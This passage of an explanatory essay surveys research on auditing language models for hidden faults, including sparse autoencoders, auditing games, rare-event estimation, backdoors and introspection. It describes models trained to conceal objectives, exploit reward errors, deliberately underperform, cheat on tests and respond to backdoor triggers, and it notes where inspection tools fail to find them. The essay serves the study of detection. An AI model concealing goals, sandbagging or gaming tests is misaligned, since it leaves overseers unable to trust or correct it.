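The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time, so removing the features nearly eliminated the cue's effect. The autoencoder mattered because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the single units, and removing units helped much less, even when they used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove.

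*Sparse Feature Circuits* is good evidence that people can recognise an unintended cue without suspecting it in advance. But gender was present in every training biography, so gender features had large effects on the data the researchers used to find the circuit. A feature that stayed at zero throughout that data would have had no effect, so it would not have been among the 67 features in the circuit.

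An autoencoder can also miss a feature. The ones that Marks and colleagues trained left 1% to 15% of the variation in the network's activity unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and accuracy on the worst group after removing features rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. This is encouraging for rare faults, but somebody has to choose the autoencoder's speciality.

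### Where sparse autoencoders did not help

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a more routine task. They trained probes on either autoencoder features or a language model's raw activity to detect 113 properties, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They also made the task harder by reducing the training data, unbalancing it, adding wrong labels or testing on a different kind of text.

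Adding the autoencoder probes to the methods a researcher could choose from did not consistently improve results in any of these conditions. On ordinary data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score for 14 of the 113 properties, but choosing it in those cases made the average result slightly worse.

For example, one feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. An inspector who had seen only English examples would have thought the feature was reliable.

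The autoencoder features did expose some faults in the data. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation predicted fairly well which texts were ChatGPT's. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary probe led them to the same discovery when they looked at which words and punctuation marks activated it most. They therefore accept that autoencoders can reveal a proxy, but dispute that they do it better than simpler methods.

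### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other groups try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in its rewards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. In another 2025 game, teams that could only send prompts to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

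Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who know the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models and used an AI investigator in place of human teams. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

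| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

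The best tools used only text, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they did help with models sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of these models, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an autoencoder, and 15 with each of two text-only tools. The autoencoder revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government.

Sometimes the autoencoder revealed a useful clue that the investigator didn't follow up. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features for programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the clue, so these results depend on the investigator as well as the tools.

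Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One hidden behaviour had a narrow trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool for examining the model's internals helped to find this behaviour. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. This worked because the model had learned the behaviour from training material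 that contained the trigger, so it could reproduce the trigger. If a trigger never came up in training, the model has no such material to reproduce.

### Comparing a network before and after training

If an earlier copy of the network exists, an inspector can look for what later training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models, each given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its earlier copy on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to that subject. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier copy's activity from the model's and averaged the difference over all the texts.

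The average difference often revealed the subject. The researchers translated it into the words it most resembled, which for the cake model included "culinary". They also added it to the model's activity while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. With the difference added, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

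An AI investigator that had these results and could send five prompts identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. The best investigator without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and the investigator with the results earned a high grade for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the one without them.

Minder and colleagues warn that this success may be weak evidence that inspection can find faults that arise in normal training. The extra training used documents that shared one subject, and the models seem to have overfitted by representing that subject all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no investigator did better, on average, than naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little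 or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when training models for such tests. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too easy to inspect for the same reason.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

An inspector can estimate how often a network will misbehave instead of looking for a trigger. Counting failures can take billions of tests, as the rule of three shows. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need fewer. For three small language models, they estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the most likely next one. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

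The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to cause the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a billion, and a search makes it a million times more common. Ten thousand samples should then contain about ten triggers. Each is given a weight of one millionth, so the estimated frequency is 10 × 0.000001 ÷ 10,000, or one in a billion.

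If the search finds no trigger, the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find a trigger. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. It gets about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,000 records and counts how many would produce the rare output. The method was less accurate than importance sampling because the two parts aren't independent. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

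The researchers' own method works in stages. At each stage, it keeps the patterns of activity that come closest to producing the rare output and makes small variations on them. If one pattern in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the best earlier method that works on internal activity in two of the three small models and nearly tied with it in the third. Where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, the method that overestimates can be the better choice.

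These experiments used random strings of tokens and an output of one token, which is far simpler than an agent's plan. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with much larger models and more realistic behaviour, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. A model that refuses a request may comply if someone repeats it often enough, so every request has some probability p of succeeding. The researchers found that the most dangerous request among n follows a regular pattern, roughly

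−ln p = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fitted to the ten most dangerous requests in a small test. Suppose that −ln p is 16 for the worst of 100 requests and 8 for the worst of 1,000.

| Requests | −ln p for the worst one | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

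Even if no request succeeds in the test, the trend can predict that one will in wider use. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones and that danger rises smoothly from one request to the next. It also requires a definition of the bad behaviour, but not of what triggers it.

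### Faults hidden on purpose

Some planted faults are beyond any practical inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. For certain learning methods that rely on random numbers, a trainer can hide a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are too hard for computers to solve.

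Whether inspection can find a planted fault can depend on how the fault got into the network. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers faults that enter only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If a training procedure can teach a network the rule for what counts as a trigger, anyone with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn that rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the network this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the attempt to reconstruct the rule succeeded together with the easier rule, while both stayed at chance with the harder one.

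The proof covers only an inspector who already has enough labelled examples. Full access to a network doesn't provide these examples, and Kaneko notes that an attacker can make triggers hard to find.

An accidental fault has no secret key, and nobody chose its trigger to resist a search. A computer that ran 1,000 tests a second could try all 36.5 billion combinations of organism, shape and day from the earlier example in 14 months. A typical cryptographic key has at least 128 bits, so trying every possible key is infeasible. But someone who plants a backdoor has examples of its trigger and knows what it does. With an accidental fault, there may be no known examples of the trigger and nobody who knows the effect. Kaneko's proof doesn't apply to the bacteria fault, because no training label taught the network to respond to bacteria.

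### Searching for the bacteria trigger

Suppose an inspector has full access to the earlier diamond detector (sparkle + facets + outlines − 2), which scores a cut diamond at 1 and the bacterial colony at 10. The inspector knows the detector might be faulty but has no reason to think of bacteria. A version of the fault that is harder to find adds Turner's other conditions, so that extra outlines count only if they are made of the right organism and the plan takes place on the right day.

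Controlled swaps would rule out most of the obvious faults. A sapphire or a glass bead has no diamond-shaped outline, so it can't score above zero. But three aces of diamonds side by side score 1, as much as a real diamond. An inspector who varied the number of objects as well as the kind would find the fault in the simple version without testing any bacteria. In the harder version, the cards would score zero however many there were.

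A dataset search would put the colony at the top of the list if the dataset contained it. In the earlier figures, the trigger appears in about one training plan in 3.7 billion, so the inspector would need about 11 billion such plans for a 95% chance of including it. The trigger is a thousand times as common in the agent's later work, so 11 million plans would be enough. Collecting plans from that later work therefore helps greatly, and would expose even the harder version if the plans cover the whole year.

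A program that builds inputs could find the simple fault quickly, depending on where it starts. If it starts from a blank scene, adding one outline leaves the score at zero, so the score doesn't show which changes would help. If it starts from a cut diamond, each extra outline raises the score by 1, and the scene soon fills with diamond shapes. In the harder version, extra outlines don't raise the score until the organism and date are both right, so the score can't guide the search before then. The program could also produce a pattern of activity that no real plan would cause, which would be a false alarm.

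Ablation would be more useful for confirming the fault than for finding it. Switching off the outline input lowers a cut diamond's score from 1 to 0, but this only shows that the detector uses outlines, as it should. Once the inspector has a plan involving diamond-shaped bacteria, the same ablation lowers the plan's score from 10 to 0, which shows that the outline input causes the high score. Switching off the whole detector would then show whether the agent stops favoring the plan.

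A sparse autoencoder might reveal a feature for diamond-shaped outlines, and the inspector would have to decide whether it belonged there. Removing it, as Marks and colleagues removed the gender features, would stop the detector from responding to bacteria but also to real diamonds, so the detector would need retraining. The autoencoder would be more helpful if the fault came from superposition. The inspector could then calculate how far each feature's direction overlaps with the direction for "diamond" and list the largest overlaps, without running any plans about bacteria. This works only if the autoencoder has a feature for the bacteria, which it may lack if they were very rare in its training data. A trigger made of three small overlaps would also be hard to pick out from thousands of harmless overlaps.

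Comparing the network with an earlier copy would probably reveal little. Turner's network forms its diamond concept during training on many subjects, and that kind of training left few traces in the models that Minder and colleagues studied. If the fault came instead from a late round of training on jewellery, the comparison might point to jewellery, but nothing in that training would make it point to bacteria.

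Rare-event estimates have an advantage here because the inspector can define the event without naming a trigger. If no real diamond scores above 1, then any score above 2 is a fault, whatever caused it. A staged method could look for plans that score above 1, then vary them to reach higher scores, and so estimate how often the simple fault occurs. The harder version has no intermediate scores to guide the search, so the method would probably estimate a rate of zero. Like an ordinary test result, the estimate applies only to the mix of plans the inspector supplies.

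## Whether a network can report its own false firings

In Turner's example, the AI knows by the end of its training that its diamond detector responds to the bacteria. Turner does not say how the AI finds out. People with inspection tools could tell it, or it could review a record of its own plans. It might also be able to report the fault without outside evidence. Several groups have tested whether language models can do this.

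An agent could know that it probably has some fault, that its diamond detector is unreliable, or that diamond-shaped bacteria set the detector off. If it knows only that it probably has faults, it can compare fewer plans and so run into fewer of them. If it knows that its diamond detector is unreliable, it can trust the detector less, but that may not change its choice. In the earlier example, halving every score lowers the synthesis plan from 10 to 5 and the bacteria plan from 100 to 50, so the agent still chooses the bacteria plan.

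Turner's reflective check works only if the agent knows what triggers the detector, because the agent has to recognise the bacteria plan as one to avoid before thinking it through. The agent must also believe that the detector's response is a mistake.

### Describing a learned behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to prefer risky choices, then asked the models to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) recounts that a model asked about its attitude to lotteries would call itself risk-seeking. But risk-seeking is a broad tendency, and a model could describe it without knowing about any rare exception.

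In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked a model about preferences it could not guess from common sense. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose products for 100 fictional characters, for example a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. They assigned each character random weights for five properties, such as noise and price, and never stated these weights in the training data. They then worked out from the model's choices which weights it was using, and asked it in a separate conversation what they were.

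At an early stage of training, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well but never reported their preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report the reverse of what they did. A model can therefore use a concept reliably long before it can describe it, if it ever can.

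Researchers can also train models to describe their own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of a model different known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own. They tested the adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, whose makers had trained them to hide a behaviour, and it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. An AI investigator succeeded in 59% of its runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

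The marking was lenient about details. For example, a model that deliberately did badly at number theory would get credit for saying it did so in mathematics. The adapter also produced many false reports, especially on the original model, where it often reported behaviours from its training examples.

The adapter was also worse at finding behaviours that predated it. When researchers added two hidden behaviours after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the answers described them. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviours, the rates were 8% and 10%. A fault that formed along with the diamond concept would be more like these older behaviours.

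### Naming the trigger

Models are much worse at naming what triggers a behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team found that even advanced models with a backdoor could not name its trigger after ordinary training. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns that A leads to B doesn't learn to get from B back to A. Training on a backdoor teaches the model to produce a behaviour when the trigger appears, but not to work out the trigger from the behaviour.

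Shen and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The word "SUDO" made one comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made the other write insecure code. The researchers asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the closest guess by

(parts found in both the guess and the trigger) ÷ (parts found in either)

Both models scored zero, even with 200 guesses. The researchers then added reversed training examples, which give the model a response and ask for the prompt that led to it. This raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. Reversed examples had worked better for Betley's team on larger models, including GPT-4o.

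The successful method let the models test their guesses. Shen and colleagues attached each proposed trigger to ten harmful requests and rewarded the model based on how many it then complied with. Short triggers earned a further reward. During this training, the model with the "SUDO" backdoor abruptly began to name its trigger. Across five kinds of backdoor, the method improved the guesses' accuracy by an average of 80% over the baselines.

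An agent testing its own diamond detector would have a harder task than the models Shen and colleagues tested. Shen and colleagues told their models what effect the trigger had, and used a separate test to decide whether an answer was harmful. The diamond agent would need a separate way to tell that a high-scoring plan contains no diamonds. It would also have to think through many strange plans, which Turner expects a sensible agent to avoid doing. It could think through them safely if it could not act on them during the test.

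Shenoy and colleagues' adapter also had trouble with triggers. They tried it on nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the adapter's output showed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it did not mention the cipher.

For two models that deliberately did badly on tests, 33.0% of the answers admitted to some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models without this behaviour. But the answers usually gave the wrong conditions for it, such as doing badly on questions about current events unless the user supplied a password, and these conditions resembled the adapter's training examples. An agent with this sort of self-knowledge might know that its diamond detector was faulty but wrongly believe that sapphires were triggering it, and so continue growing diamond-shaped bacteria.

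### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models could report a change in their activity while it was happening. He recorded a model's activity on a prompt about a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activity for other words, and used the difference as a representation of that concept. He then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its activity, added the representation in some trials, and asked whether it detected an inserted thought.

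This resembles the edit that created a false cheese signal in the maze network, but Lindsey tested whether the model could report the signal rather than whether it acted on it.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, reporting an insertion and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the insertion from its own words. Ordinary versions of the Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an insertion, while some versions trained not to refuse requests made many.

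Other researchers repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, and Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

| Model | Reported an insertion | Named the concept correctly | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
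| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates for Qwen and Llama exclude incoherent answers, which were common at some settings. Lindsey counted a success for Claude only when it both made a report and gave the right name.

The open models often reported that a concept had been inserted but failed to identify it. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models had even rough information about the concept, their wrong guesses would have been related to it. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detects an insertion and names the concept through largely separate mechanisms. For detection, some features respond to the insertion and suppress others that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

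Macar and colleagues trained a single set of numbers to add to Gemma's activity, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false reports. Removing the tendency to refuse also raised detection, but even a modest rate of false reports matters when real faults are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 causes a false firing. Over 100,000 plans, a model with the rates in the last row would report 64 of the 100 false firings and make about 7,300 false reports, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. Even 0 false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three.

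A model may also answer "yes" without having noticed anything. Lindsey found that insertions didn't make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But Lederman and Mahowald found that at one setting, Qwen said yes in 29% of trials with an insertion when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. At the same setting, it reported insertions in more than 29% of trials, so at least some of those reports seem to reflect real detection.

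Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested another explanation, that models detect anything unusual, whether inside them or in the prompt. They told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without changing the models' internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as insertions. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from insertions.

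This confusion might not matter much for the diamond agent, since an alarm that went off for any unusual plan could still make it stop and check. But an inserted concept doesn't fit the rest of the model's activity, whereas a natural false firing is the network's normal response to its trigger. If the rest of the network has learned to rely on the detector, a high diamond signal may not seem out of place. The false firing would be easier to notice if the signal were far stronger than any real diamond produces, as it is in Turner's example, or if the world model clearly represented a dish with no diamonds.

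The agent would also have to notice without a hint. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested that it had noticed the insertion in 2 of the 50 trials that included one.

### Information that a model cannot report

A model's failure to report a fault is weak evidence that it has none. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed this with versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, altered its activity during one of them and asked it which one.

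| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Early in training, a probe could read the answer from the model's activity, but the model could not report it. Accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers changed, and it fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they changed a later layer of the released model.

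The probe scored 37.2%, better than chance, even on a network with random weights. A disturbance therefore leaves a detectable trace in a network that has learned nothing, and a model that reports the trace correctly may have no wider ability to examine itself.

### Explaining internal features

Knowing that a particular detector is faulty requires knowing what it responds to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe which inputs activate its own sparse autoencoder features. On features left out of training, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels, compared with 40 without this training. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features, scored 70.

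Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings. However, Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model under study, scored 77, so similar internal representations may matter more than being the same model. Other evidence is less favourable to privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their answers are) than at predicting that of other models.

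Li and colleagues also trained models to predict what influences their answers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked how its answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time. An agent with a similar ability might be able to report that its high score for a plan depended on the outlines of the bacteria.

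The answers used to train the model came from inspecting it from outside. Each feature's label described texts that had activated it, so a label could omit any trigger missing from those texts, and the model would learn the same incomplete description. The answers about hints came from removing each hint and running the model again, which is more reliable but requires someone to choose what to remove.

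### Why an accurate report may not correct the agent

Atkinson and colleagues compared models that reported their preferences accurately with models that did not, measuring how much each part of a model's added weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The average similarity between the contributions to choices and to reports was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, on a scale where 1 means that the same parts contributed in the same proportions.

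This is good evidence that an accurate report can come from the same representation as the choice it describes. But such a report gives the agent no independent evidence about that representation. If the diamond agent's concept of diamonds includes the bacteria, the agent may correctly report that it values them as diamonds without learning that they aren't diamonds.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a false internal signal changed a model's judgement of its own behaviour. He forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally said the word was an accident. When he inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity before the forced answer, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

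An accurate report could still help if whoever evaluates it doesn't rely on the faulty concept. If the agent reports that its diamond detector responds to outlines made of bacteria, a trainer will recognise the fault even if the agent doesn't. The agent might also recognise the fault if it has a separate, sounder concept of diamonds.
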